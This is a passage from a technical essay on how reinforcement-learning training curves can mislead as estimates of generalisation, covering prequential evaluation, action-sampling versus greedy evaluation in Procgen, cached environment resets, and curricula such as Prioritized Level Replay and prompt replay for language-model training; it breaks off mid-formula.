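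Progressive validation uses its test examples for training too. In a small experiment, it gave both a better predictor and a more accurate error estimate with 15 examples than an ordinary hold-out did with 19 (nine for training and ten for testing). When a generator supplies the instances, new ones are easy to produce, and the method instead saves the episodes that a separate test would require.

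Blum and colleagues also proved that the variance of the progressive estimate is no larger than that of a separate test of the combined predictor on equally many new examples. The maze example shows why. Suppose half of the last 1,000 policies solve 40% of new mazes and the other half solve 80%. A separate test that picks a policy at random for each episode has a success probability of 0.6 and a variance per episode of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The training curve uses each policy exactly once, which removes the variance due to picking policies at random. Its variance per episode is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.2, which is 0.20.

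The more general idea goes back to Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, which introduced the "prequential" approach, a name that combines "predictive" and "sequential". A forecaster predicts the next observation, sees it, and only then updates. Dawid calls the central rule "no peeping" in the slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*. Cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set, only partly follows this rule because, as Dawid points out in *Prequential Analysis*, two observations can each contribute to the forecast of the other. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* identifies two distinguishing features of the prequential approach: later observations are never used to predict earlier ones, and the forecaster predicts each outcome exactly once. By contrast, an agent with a fixed set of levels faces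 each level many times.

Dawid holds that a forecasting system should be assessed only on the forecasts it made and the outcomes that followed. Such an assessment requires no assumption about where the data come from. A training curve likewise accurately records how the agent did in the episodes it played, whatever the instances were. Using the curve to estimate performance on instances the agent has not met requires the independent draw in step 2.

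Haug et al. (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, call prequential evaluation, or "test-then-train", the most common strategy in practice for evaluating models that learn from a data stream. *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (2026) applies it to forecasts of which students will become inactive on an online learning platform. Haug et al. warn that it gives lower scores than periodic tests on held-out data, because it also counts the poor early predictions. A running average drops each result after W episodes, so early failures affect a training curve less, but the curve still lags behind the agent's current performance while the agent is improving.

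Online-to-batch conversion turns the same record into a guarantee about a predictor that someone can actually use. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, start from any algorithm that passes once through n independent examples, suffering a loss between 0 and 1 on each before learning from it. The central lemma, already in the conference version of the paper, is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average expected loss of the successive predictors is at most

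(total loss)/n + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

The lemma does not depend on how the algorithm learns or how many parameters it has, so it applies to a large neural network as well as to a straight line. The lemma is looser than the bound of Blum and colleagues. For 1,000 episodes and a two-sided error of 0.05, it would allow a failure probability of 57% instead of 1.3%. It is looser because its proof uses only the fact that each piece of luck dₖ lies between −1 and 1. For a given policy, dₖ lies between −R(πₖ) and 1 − R(πₖ), an interval half as wide.

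Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues get a single predictor by averaging the predictions of all the successive ones if the loss is convex (roughly, if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses). Otherwise, they rescore each predictor on the examples that arrived after it, add a penalty if there were few of them, and keep the best. An agent's return is not convex in this sense, and rescoring an old policy means playing new episodes with it. But at least one of the last W policies is as good as their average, and choosing one of those W policies at random gives that average in expectation.

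### Learning speed as a stand-in for generalisation

Researchers who compare methods often want to know which one generalises better from a limited number of instances, rather than how well a given agent does on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues' case for unbounded training curves concerns this comparison of methods. If every level is new, the agent cannot overfit to any subset of levels and has to keep generalising to raise its return. A method whose curve climbs faster should therefore be better at finding skills that carry over to new levels.

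They tried this with the small network from the set-size experiments and the deeper one from an earlier agent called IMPALA, training each on unbounded levels and on one fixed set of 500, with three runs per setting. The deeper network learned substantially faster on unbounded levels and also did better with the fixed set. A still larger version, with five blocks of layers instead of three and twice as many channels, improved on it in both settings. Here the unbounded curves and the limited-data comparison gave the same ranking.

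Cobbe and colleagues did not expect this to hold in general. They argued that well-chosen hyperparameters (settings of the learning algorithm, such as the size of each update) may speed up training but are less likely to improve generalisation. With unlimited levels, there is no gap between training and test performance to reduce, so a method that helps only by preventing memorisation shows no benefit, and may look worse if it slows learning.

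Kirk and colleagues similarly think that training on the full distribution and testing on held-out seeds measures how well an algorithm optimises, and tests generalisation only weakly, by ruling out memorisation. They still think this should be the standard way to evaluate reinforcement learning, because it resembles more real uses than testing in the training environment does.

Evidence from image classification suggests that the two abilities are more closely linked than Cobbe and colleagues feared. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) trained pairs of identical networks. One network in each pair went through 50,000 images 100 times, while the other went through 5 million images once, making the same number of updates without repeating an image. No real data set of the right kind was large enough, so they used a generative model to produce 6 million small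 pictures and a second network to label them.

They split the test error of the network with repeated images into two parts:

test error with repeated images = test error with fresh images + the difference between the two.

Nakkiran and colleagues call the second part the bootstrap error, and they found that it was small for standard networks of several designs. For 500 randomly generated designs, the two test errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other, even though the networks trained on repeated images fitted those images much better than new ones. The agreement also held across three learning rates, the kind of hyperparameter Cobbe and colleagues had in mind. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a network generalises well from limited data largely because it learns quickly from fresh data.

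The claim applies only until the training error on the repeated images falls to 1%. After that, the network trained on repeated images hardly changes, while the one trained on fresh images keeps improving. The differences were also larger with small training sets and without random crops and flips of the images. In a simple linear regression with 1,000 input variables and only 20 examples, fresh data gave a far better result than repeated data, so fast learning from fresh data is weak evidence of fast learning from repeated data.

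The CoinRun scores allow a rough version of the same comparison, since all the agents trained for the same number of steps. The set of 16,000 levels is the closest match to the 100 repetitions in the image experiments. After training on it, the small network solves 2.5 percentage points fewer new levels than after training on an unbounded set of levels, and the deeper network solves 0.5 points fewer. With 500 levels, the shortfalls are 19.5 and 18.0 points. The small network was still failing 2% of its 500 training levels, so the 1% cut-off does not explain its shortfall, which is probably due to the small number of levels.

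The deeper network's lead on new levels also changes with the size of the training set. It is zero with 100 levels, 10 points with 500, 18 with 4,000 and 10 with 16,000. With unbounded levels the lead is 8 points, so one can tell from this comparison which network will be better for sets of 500 levels or more, but not by how much.

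## Which policy the logged curve describes

When every episode uses a new instance, each return on the curve is a fair test of the policy that played that episode. But people usually care about the final policy, whose parameters they save as a checkpoint. If the run ends with an update, that policy has played none of the episodes on the curve.

### The lag of a running average

Suppose an agent updates after every 20 episodes, and its last five policies solve 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70% of new mazes. A running average over the last 100 episodes is then about 60%, while the latest policy solves 70% and the checkpoint, one update later, perhaps 75%. The average would also be about 60% if four policies in a row solved 70% and a bad update cut the fifth to 20%.

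*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) shows such a collapse on a learning curve for the Atari game Centipede, where one method reaches a high score early and then loses it.

The *Logger* page of the manual for Stable-Baselines3, a widely used software library, gives 100 episodes as the default window. The number of policies this covers depends on how many copies of the environment run in parallel. With 16 copies and 256 steps in each between updates, PPO updates every 4,096 steps. If episodes last 200 steps, about 20 finish in that time, so the window covers about five policies. With 256 copies, more than 300 episodes finish between updates, so the logged curve lags only slightly behind the current policy. The lag also hardly matters once performance has levelled off.

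Machado and colleagues nevertheless recommend reporting average performance over the last 100 training episodes, at several points in the run, because they want agents to perform well while still learning. A test after training would not penalise an agent for only exploring until then. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes online returns, which the agent earns while learning, from offline returns, which come from separate episodes with the current policy. The online return is relevant for a heating controller that learns in an occupied house, because the residents experience its performance during learning, while the offline return is relevant for a game-playing agent that stops learning before its release.

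### Exploration during training

An agent has to try actions that do not currently look best in order to discover better ones. DQN, a common algorithm for Atari games, estimates the future return of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random instead. This rule is called ε-greedy. The random actions lower the returns recorded during training.

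Exploration can lower the logged score substantially. In a 20-step task where one of four actions is right at each step and the other three end the episode with a score of 0, a policy that always picks the right action scores 1 without exploration. With ε = 0.05, it gets through each step with probability 1 − 0.05 × 3/4 = 0.9625 and through all 20 with probability 0.9625²⁰, or about 0.47, so its training curve would level off there.

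Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* recommends a separate test environment for this reason, and describes the training curve as a good proxy that underestimates the agent's true performance. The sample log in the manual shows a mean return of −227 in training and −157 in evaluation, although the lag of the average could explain part of the difference.

Random actions can also help, for example by freeing an agent that is stuck. Machado and colleagues note that in Atari games, ε-greedy policies tend to score higher than policies that always take the action with the highest estimated value. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a reinforcement-learning software framework, compared training and evaluation scores over five runs and found minimal difference at the framework's default exploration rates. Because the effect of random actions varies, no standard correction converts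 a training score into a test score.

PPO does not need a separate ε because the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities during training. An evaluator can do the same or always take the most probable action, and the choice can matter a lot, as Keshari's results below show.

### Short episodes finish first

When environments run in parallel, each one normally starts a new episode as soon as its current one ends. *The Value of Autoresetting* explains that waiting for the slowest environment would waste a lot of time when episode lengths vary. As a side effect, short episodes are over-represented among the first results.

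For example, an agent might solve half of all mazes, always in 50 steps, and wander around the other half until the limit of 500. Sixteen copies of the environment start together. After 50 steps, about eight have finished, all with a return of 1, and start new mazes. About four of those finish by step 100, two more by step 150, and so on. Just before step 500, about 16 episodes have finished, all successfully, so the curve shows a success rate of 100% even though the agent solves only half of all mazes. The first eight failures finish at step 500. Over a long run the imbalance disappears, because the slow episodes finish too.

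Each maze was still drawn independently. The bias arises because an episode's outcome affects how soon its return enters the average. In games where the agent plays until it dies, the bias instead lowers the average. *Evaluation*, a guide to testing agents, describes this case when it warns that saving the first 10 results from parallel environments favours shorter episodes, "which likely earned lower returns."

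Some curves weight episodes by length on purpose. Patterson and colleagues plot an episode's return at every one of its steps, so a 500-step episode counts ten times as much as a 50-step one. They do this to compare agents after equal amounts of experience, since one agent may spend 9,999 steps on its first episode and another only 100. For the agent that solves half its mazes, the long-run average of such a curve is 50/550, or 9%. This is the share of its steps spent in mazes it goes on to solve, rather than its success rate of 50%.

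### Episodes that span updates

PPO updates the network after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the episodes have finished. In robot simulation this number is often much smaller than the episode length, as Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) describe in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. With 16 steps between updates, a 500-step episode spans about 31 updates, so more than 30 policies contribute to its return.

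The derivation for fresh instances assumed that the policy stays the same throughout an episode. If it changes, the agent can learn from a maze while still inside it. For example, if the agent spends 250 steps in a dead end and an update then makes the moves that led there less probable, it plays the rest of the episode with a policy that has already trained on that maze. A frozen policy doesn't have this advantage when it is tested. The advantage is probably small when many environments run in parallel, because each maze supplies only a small part of the batch, about 6% with 16 environments and 0.4% with 256. An agent that trains in a single environment could gain more.

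Older policies also affect which situations the current policy faces. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) analyses the return computed from a batch of short stretches, with some environments early in their episodes and others late. This return correctly estimates the average for the mixture of situations in the batch. But earlier policies brought the environments into those situations, and the current policy might have reached different ones. The paper derives a bound on the resulting bias.

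Bharthulwar and colleagues focus mainly on how synchronised episodes harm learning. If all environments start together and updates are frequent, one batch contains only the beginnings of episodes, the next contains only a slightly later stretch, and the agent forgets the beginnings before they recur. Starting the environments at different points in the episode improved learning in their robot tasks. It should also smooth the curve, because synchronised episodes of equal length all end at the same time, and their returns are recorded together.

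### Two scores from the same parameters

Keshari measured how much the rule for choosing actions matters when everything else stays fixed. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games, on the easy setting. Each game had six runs of 8 million steps, with three training seeds for each of two network designs. Keshari then tested each final checkpoint on the training levels and on 100 held-out ones, once by sampling actions from the policy's probabilities and once by always taking the most probable action. Each combination got 384 episodes. The random floor is the return of a policy that chose uniformly among the 15 available actions, tested on the same sets of levels with the same procedure.

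These are the mean returns on held-out levels:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

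In miner, sampling actions from the policy scored about five times the floor and beat it in all six runs. With the same parameters, always taking the most probable action scored below the floor in all six. In fruitbot, taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling in every run. In starpilot, where the policies concentrated most on a few actions, the difference between the two methods was within the noise.

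Using one rule on training levels and the other on held-out levels can look like severe overfitting. The miner agents averaged 7.48 on their training levels with sampled actions and 0.60 on held-out levels with the most probable action, an apparent gap of 6.88. With sampled actions on both, the gap is 1.55. The mistake is easy to make in Stable-Baselines3. PPO samples its actions during training, but the library's evaluation function takes the most probable action by default, according to its *Evaluation Helper*.

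Keshari's preferred explanation for how a trained policy can do worse than random play is that the policy often gives its actions nearly equal probabilities. If "walk into the wall" has a probability of 0.26 and the three other moves slightly less each, an agent that always takes the most probable action walks into the wall, sees the same picture and does it again until time runs out, whereas an agent that samples its actions soon moves on.

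Another possible cause is that several Procgen actions have identical effects. In miner, three different actions move the character left. If each has probability 0.2 and moving up has 0.3, the policy goes left 60% of the time, but its most probable single action is up. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The scores did not recover. Miner fell to 0.47 and heist to 0.08. This result supports the first explanation but does not prove it, partly because the grouping was imperfect. The grouping also lowered the score in starpilot, where it should have made little difference.

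### Heist and the random floor

In heist the agent collects keys to reach a gem, for a return of 10 or nothing. Keshari extended the heist runs to 25 million steps:

| Heist | Training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 |
| Sampled, 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 |
| Sampled, 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 |
| Most probable action, 25 million steps | 3.55 | 0.92 |

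With longer training, the share of training levels the agents completed rose from 44% to 69%. They completed about 30% of held-out levels, as did random play. Without the random-play baseline, a held-out return of 3.00 would look like partial generalisation. The last row is more surprising, because agents that had clearly learned their training levels appear to do no better than random play on them when they always take the most probable action.

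The floor differs by 0.39 between the two sets of levels. That difference is about what chance would produce in samples of this size, but it is a quarter of the 1.54 gap that Keshari measured in heist after 8 million steps, so there is good reason to measure the floor on both sets.

Beating random play is a weak test of generalisation. Cobbe and colleagues set the zero point of their normalised Procgen scores with a policy trained without seeing the screen. Such a policy can still learn useful habits, and its reference score in coinrun is 5, well above the 3.28 of random play. By that stricter standard, Keshari's coinrun and dodgeball agents had learned little or nothing that carried over to new levels. Training can also make an agent worse on new levels. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on only 50 levels of Procgen's maze game, its return on new levels declined and ended below that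 of the untrained policy.

The choice of test levels also affected the results. Unless the experimenter sets a seed, Procgen picks a different subset of levels for each evaluation. Keshari compared the held-out returns of the two network designs in heist on three such subsets. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. Whether the same checkpoints showed a statistically significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05 therefore depended on which levels were picked.

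The study covers only one algorithm and half of the Procgen games, and six runs per game were too few to tell whether the sampled bigfish and bossfight agents beat the floor. Most of the agents had trained only briefly, and they averaged 0.19 on held-out levels on the normalised scale, where 1 is the maximum. Better-trained policies often put more probability on a single action, which should make the results of the two action rules more similar, although in heist they still differed widely after 25 million steps. The longer runs also used 256 parallel environments instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only reason for the higher training return.

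### What twelve codebases do

Keshari also audited the published evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their PPO-style agents. In nine of them, the evaluation code does not set this explicitly but inherits it from elsewhere in the program.

Six of the eleven projects, including the original Procgen code, take their test returns from episodes that run inside the training loop. The agent plays held-out levels alongside its training levels but does not learn from them, and the reported test return is a running mean. These projects measure training returns the same way, so comparing the two is fair. However, both are averages over a series of recent policies rather than measurements of the final one. Keshari did not measure how much these averages differ from tests of a fixed checkpoint, and does not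 claim that any published result is wrong.

The twelfth project trains on the full distribution of levels, and its published code has no held-out test. Its training curve therefore has to serve as the test, even though the lag and the sampled actions affect it.

### When to sample

For a PPO agent, sampling tests the policy that the algorithm trained, and it is the only rule that allows a direct comparison with the training curve. Sampling can also work better on unfamiliar instances. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent must name the item of clothing in a picture, loses a point for each wrong guess, and continues until it is right. On the training pictures, the best policy always gives the correct label. On a new picture, an agent that always gives the same answer will never finish if its first guess is wrong, while an agent that samples can try other labels.

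Suppose the evidence from training leaves an 80% chance that a new picture shows a shirt and a 20% chance that it shows a coat. An agent that says "shirt" every time, with a limit of 20 guesses, loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If it has no memory of its earlier guesses but says "shirt" with probability q, the expected loss without a limit is

0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q) − 1.

This is 1 for q = 0.8 and reaches its minimum of 0.8 at q = 2/3. In general, the best memoryless policy chooses each guess in proportion to the square root of the probability that it is correct. An agent that remembers its first guess loses only 0.2 points on average, because it can switch to "coat" if that guess is wrong.

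But randomness does not always help. The right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose methods for making policies more random can do arbitrarily badly. Ideally, an agent would act decisively in mazes like those it knows and explore in unfamiliar ones.

If the finished system will always take the most probable action, as a designer might require of a robot near people, it should be evaluated that way, even if it would score higher by sampling. In DQN and similar algorithms, the trained policy takes the action with the highest estimate, and ε is used to collect experience. An evaluator should include ε only if the agent will also use it after training. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation advises PPO users to try the most probable action because it frequently gives better results. It did in fruitbot, but in miner it would have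 eliminated nearly all of the agent's return.

### Testing a saved checkpoint

A separate test can avoid all these problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends freezing the policy, switching off exploration unless the test is about random behaviour, and running several episodes for each scenario and seed. With frozen parameters, the same policy plays every step of every episode, so there is no lag and no learning within an instance. The evaluator can also choose one action rule and use it for the training levels, the new levels and the comparison with random play.

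Short episodes still finish first when the policy is frozen, so the evaluation function in Stable-Baselines3 divides the episodes among the parallel environments in advance. In the example with 16 mazes, each environment would contribute one episode, and the evaluator would wait 500 steps for the failures and measure a success rate of about 50%. *Evaluation* adds that the environments must be reset before each test, because otherwise the first episodes start partway through, wherever another policy left them.

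For test and training returns to be comparable, the test must also define an episode and its rewards as training does. Machado and colleagues point out that some Atari agents trained on episodes that ended with each lost life but were tested on whole games. Returns from the two are not on the same scale.

The Stable-Baselines3 documentation suggests testing at regular intervals during training, usually on 5 to 20 episodes. With so few episodes, the result on one maze can move the success rate by 5 to 20 percentage points. The best checkpoint's score is therefore probably due partly to luck, as is the highest point of a curve. Machado and colleagues recommend testing that checkpoint again, independently. With a generator, the second test can use instances that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

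## When instances are reused or the way they are chosen changes

Even when a generator has billions of seeds, one wrong argument in the code, or a library that stores old starting states to save time, can turn per-episode resampling into training on a fixed instance set. A curriculum, which changes which instances come up as training proceeds, causes a different problem. Every instance may be new, but the agent no longer sees them in the proportions p(c) that define its expected return.

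### What happens at a reset

Each episode begins with a call to the environment's reset function. The function takes the next few numbers from a random sequence and hands them to the generator, which builds the maze. It then puts the agent at the start and returns the first observation. In Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for such environments, the caller can pass this function a seed to restart the random sequence from that seed. Otherwise, the sequence continues from where the previous episode left off.

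If a training loop passes seed 42 at every reset, the agent gets the same maze in every episode. This mistake is easy to make because experimenters set seeds to make their results repeatable. The loop should pass a seed only once, at the first reset. Gymnasium's wrapper for automatic resets, which starts a new episode whenever one ends, calls the reset function without a seed.

Parallel environments need different seeds. If 16 copies all start from seed 42, they generate the same series of mazes, and a slow copy reaches mazes the agent has already trained on in faster copies. A test environment that uses the training seed has a similar flaw, because it starts with the first mazes of the training run.

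Procgen has settings for choosing levels, and EnvPool's *Procgen* page lists their defaults. num_levels is the number of levels in the set, and its default of 0 means no limit. start_level is the lowest seed in the set, so an agent with num_levels at 200 and start_level at 0 trains on levels 0 to 199. Keshari's held-out levels correspond to num_levels at 100 and start_level at 1000. If use_sequential_levels is on, finishing a level leads straight to the next one within the same episode. Also setting num_levels to 1 produces the fixed order of levels that Cobbe and colleagues tested.

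Procgen's exploration mode always sets num_levels to 1 and start_level to a seed specific to the game, so an experimenter who asks for unlimited levels gets just one.

### Stored starting states

Building a new instance can take far longer than a step within it. In *Jumanji* (2023), a suite of environments that includes a Rubik's cube, resetting the cube takes 100 times as much computation as one move. This extra computation is hard to avoid in JAX, a Python library that can run thousands of copies of an environment at once on a graphics processor. When many copies run together and each must either reset or continue, JAX computes both results for every copy at every step and keeps one. In *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), a survival game with generated worlds, this method would discard more than 99% of the worlds it builds.

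Brax, a physics simulator for training robots, saves computation by building one starting state per copy of the environment and restoring it whenever that copy's episode ends. A developer refers to this state by its name in the code, first_pipeline_state, in the discussion of vyeevani's (2023) proposal in the Brax repository, *Increase modularization of training wrappers*. Another JAX library, EvoRL, offers the same method as a faster alternative to real resets, and a comment in its source code describes it as "Brax-style AutoReset: no randomness in reset." MuJoCo Playground supports both full and cached resets, and its robot tasks come with tests for each, as dparikh79 (2026) mentions in *Preserve terminal observation in BraxAutoResetWrapper for truncation bootstrap*.

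The names of these functions don't reliably indicate whether they reuse an instance. Brax's AutoResetWrapper restores the old state, but the wrapper of the same name in *JaxUED* (2024), a library for experiments with curricula, draws a new level. JaxUED's AutoReplayWrapper keeps the old level.

ManiSkill, a simulator for robot arms, has an optional wrapper that caches starting states for reuse at resets. According to the *Cached Reset* page, the wrapper by default stores as many starting states as there are parallel environments. On a cube-stacking task with 256 environments and camera images, a reset took 0.167 seconds without the cache and 0.005 seconds with it. Without images, the time fell only from 0.007 to 0.004 seconds. The cache holds the state of the simulation, such as the positions of the cubes, but not shapes or textures. Most ManiSkill tasks change those only when the program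 rebuilds or reconfigures the environment with a new seed.

Craftax uses a different method, which Matthews and colleagues call optimistic resets. At every step, the program builds one new world for every 16 copies of the environment and assigns these worlds to the copies that have just finished an episode. With 1,024 copies and episodes of about 200 steps, roughly five copies finish per step, and 64 new worlds are available. If more than 64 copies finish at once, some have to share a world, but Matthews and colleagues put the probability of this below 1 in 10¹⁰. The method makes training about twice as fast.

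That calculation assumes that the copies finish independently. If every episode lasted exactly 500 steps and all 1,024 copies started together, they would finish together, and each new world would go to 16 of them. The curve would be noisier but still a fair estimate, provided the policy did not change during the episode, because none of the 16 copies would have trained on the world beforehand. If success depended only on the world, the 1,024 returns would be no more informative than 64 independent ones, and their average would have four times the standard deviation it would have if all 1,024 were independent.

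### A million episodes from 256 starts

With a cache, the agent starts from the same states again long after it has trained on them. ManiSkill's source code picks a stored state uniformly at random at every reset. With 256 stored states and 1 million episodes, the agent starts from each state about 3,900 times. Only 256 of the million episodes start from a state the agent hasn't trained on, so the training curve estimates the return on the cached states.

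Brax-style resets also weight the training curve toward starts with short episodes, because each copy of the environment is tied to its own starting state. Suppose the agent solves half of 256 starts, always in 50 steps, and fails on the other half after 500. While a copy with a hard start plays one episode, a copy with an easy start plays ten. The curve then shows a success rate of 10/11, or 91%, although the agent solves only half of the starts. With independent draws, this advantage of short episodes disappears over a long run, but with Brax-style resets it is permanent. Over a million episodes, the agent plays each easy start about 7,100 times and each hard one about 710 times.

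How much a cache matters depends on what the stored state contains. If it contains only the initial pose of a robot, 256 states may be plenty, since about ten starting seeds were enough for good generalisation in Acrobot. If it contains a whole maze or game level, the agent trains on 256 levels, far too few to prevent overfitting in CoinRun.

An experimenter can enlarge the cache or refill it regularly. An example in ManiSkill's documentation uses 16,384 states, which reduces the use of each state to about 61 starts per million episodes. A set of that size was almost large enough for CoinRun but much too small for RandomMazes.

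### Counting distinct instances

An experimenter can find most of these problems by recording a hash of the starting state (a short fingerprint that is always the same for identical data) at every reset, then comparing the number of distinct hashes with the number of resets.

The check does not take long. Among n resets from N equally likely instances, the expected number of matching pairs is

n(n − 1) / (2N).

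If resets draw uniformly at random, 100 resets from a cache of 256 states should produce about 19 matching pairs. For 1,000 resets from 100,000 instances, the expected number is 5, and the probability of seeing no match is below 1%. With 2³² seeds, a million resets should produce only about 116. The count has to include later episodes in each environment copy, because 256 Brax environments begin in 256 different states and their first episodes alone would show no matches.

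The program should hash everything that defines the instance: the walls, the goal, the agent's position, and any shapes or physical properties that the simulator stores elsewhere. Hashing only the first observation would produce false matches in RandomMazes, where many different mazes look the same within the agent's 9 × 9 patch. A program can also draw a new seed and still load an old state, so comparing seeds can miss repeats. The hash should leave out step counters and stored random numbers, which can differ between identical instances. Some matches are legitimate because RandomMazes includes very small mazes with few possible layouts. Calling the generator directly with new seeds shows how many matches to expect.

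### When the mix changes

Suppose a policy solves 90% of easy mazes and 30% of hard ones. If 80% of the training mazes are easy, the expected height of the curve is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

If a curriculum then switches to 20% easy and 80% hard mazes, the height becomes

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

The curve drops by 36 percentage points although the policy is unchanged. If the policy had meanwhile improved to 95% on easy mazes and 50% on hard ones, the curve would be at 0.59, still a drop of 19 points.

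The derivation for fresh instances assumed that the generator draws the k-th context from p(c), whatever happened earlier. Under a curriculum it draws from some other distribution qₖ(c), and the expected return of the episode is

E[Gₖ | h] = Σ qₖ(c) V(πₖ, c).

Both the policy πₖ and the mix of instances qₖ can change from one episode to the next, and the training curve does not separate their effects. Most curricula raise the difficulty when the agent does well, which hides some of its progress. Reasoning Gym and RLVE, two collections of generated problems for language models, can also raise the difficulty in this way.

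In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) describe a widely used example for walking robots. In their version, each group of 32 simulated robots trains on one terrain, scaled to one of 11 grades from flat to full difficulty. A group moves up a grade if at least half of its robots succeed, and down if they cover less than half the commanded distance on average. Because this rule adjusts difficulty to performance, the training success rate can stay roughly steady while the robots get much better.

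Gilewicz and colleagues compared fourteen curricula on five four-legged robots. They could not have used training curves for the comparison, because the methods trained on different terrain. One used every difficulty, for example, while another used easy terrain at a tenth of full difficulty. They instead tested every final policy on the same terrains, including 2,048 random ones at a quarter of full difficulty. On these terrains, one of the robots, Go1, succeeded 34.9% of the time after training on the full range, 61.6% after training on easy terrain, and 62.3% after training with the graded curriculum.

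### Prioritized Level Replay

Some curricula choose individual instances rather than difficulty grades. The best-known example comes from Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*. The method needs no measure of difficulty and no access to the inside of the generator. It only has to be able to return to a level, which the level's seed makes possible. An episode runs as follows:

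1. The program decides at random whether to use a new level or replay an old one. With a finite training set, replays become more likely as the agent visits more of the set.
2. For a new level, the program draws one that the agent has not met. For a replay, it draws from the levels already visited, with the probabilities given below.
3. The agent plays the level, and the learning algorithm trains on the episode as usual.
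4. The program gives the level a score, which is roughly the average size of the errors in the agent's own predictions of its return during that episode.

The probability of replaying level i is

(1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i).

P_S(i) is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1. P_C(i) is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level, so that old scores get rechecked. The constants ρ and β set the balance. The Procgen experiments set both to 0.1, which gives an extreme exponent of 10. By the formula, about 90% of replays then go to whichever level currently has the highest score. Matthews and colleagues used gentler settings in Craftax, with β = 1, ρ = 0.3 and 4,000 stored levels, which give the top level about 8% of replays.

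Jiang and colleagues expect high scores for levels at the edge of the agent's ability. In a simplified case, the agent solves a level with probability p and correctly predicts a return of p. Its error is 1 − p when it succeeds and p when it fails, so the average error is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is 0.5 for p = 0.5, 0.42 for p = 0.3, 0.18 for p = 0.9, and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. In the earlier example, the hard mazes would rank above the easy ones and pull the curve down. But the score comes from the latest episode alone, so one unlucky failure on an easy level can also put that level at the top. This makes it hard to predict whether the curve will be too low or too high.

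In the grid-world experiments in *Prioritized Level Replay*, the replay probabilities shifted from easier to harder levels during training. Jiang and colleagues measured test returns separately throughout. In one task, an agent that replayed levels from a set of 6,000 scored higher on the test than one that drew uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion levels. In Procgen, with 200 training levels per game, test returns were on average 28% higher with prioritized replay than with uniform draws, and the improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games.

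The method also works with an unlimited supply of levels, in which case the program stores a limited number with the highest scores. Replaying these levels repeats instances in a run that would otherwise have hardly any repeats. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same mixture of ranks and waiting times to choose levels from its buffer.

Matthews and colleagues measured the difference between replayed and normally generated levels in Craftax. Besides Prioritized Level Replay, they tested ACCEL, a related method that makes small changes to stored levels as well as replaying them. In one version of ACCEL, which swaps two tiles of the map at random, agents collected diamonds in more than 30% of replayed levels but only 7% of normal ones. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the edited levels may have been easier, for instance with more resources near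 the start. This version came last when they tested all the agents on 20 normally generated levels. Its returns on replayed levels alone would have greatly overstated how well its agents performed on normal ones.

### Prompts that are always or never solved

The same kind of selection is common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The prompt is the problem instance, the model's response is the episode, and the return is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

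In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the responses are right or all are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens often. For example, a model that solves a prompt 95% of the time gets all 16 responses in a group right with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. If a share p of the group is right, the average distance between a reward and the group's mean is 2p(1 − p), the same expression as for the replayed levels, and it is again largest at p = 0.5.

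Generating responses takes most of the computing time, so researchers try to avoid prompts that produce no learning signal. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) keeps a buffer of useful prompts. After each training step, a prompt enters the buffer if the model solved it in 25% to 75% of its attempts. After a 10-step wait, the method can reuse the prompt up to 15 times, giving priority to prompts with success rates closest to 50%. At most three quarters of each 32-prompt batch comes from the buffer, and the rest comes from the full data set. The buffer stores only the prompts, so the current model generates 16 new responses each time a prompt is reused.

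If the replayed prompts have an average reward of 0.5 and make up a share ε of the batch, the logged reward is

(1 − ε)R + 0.5ε,

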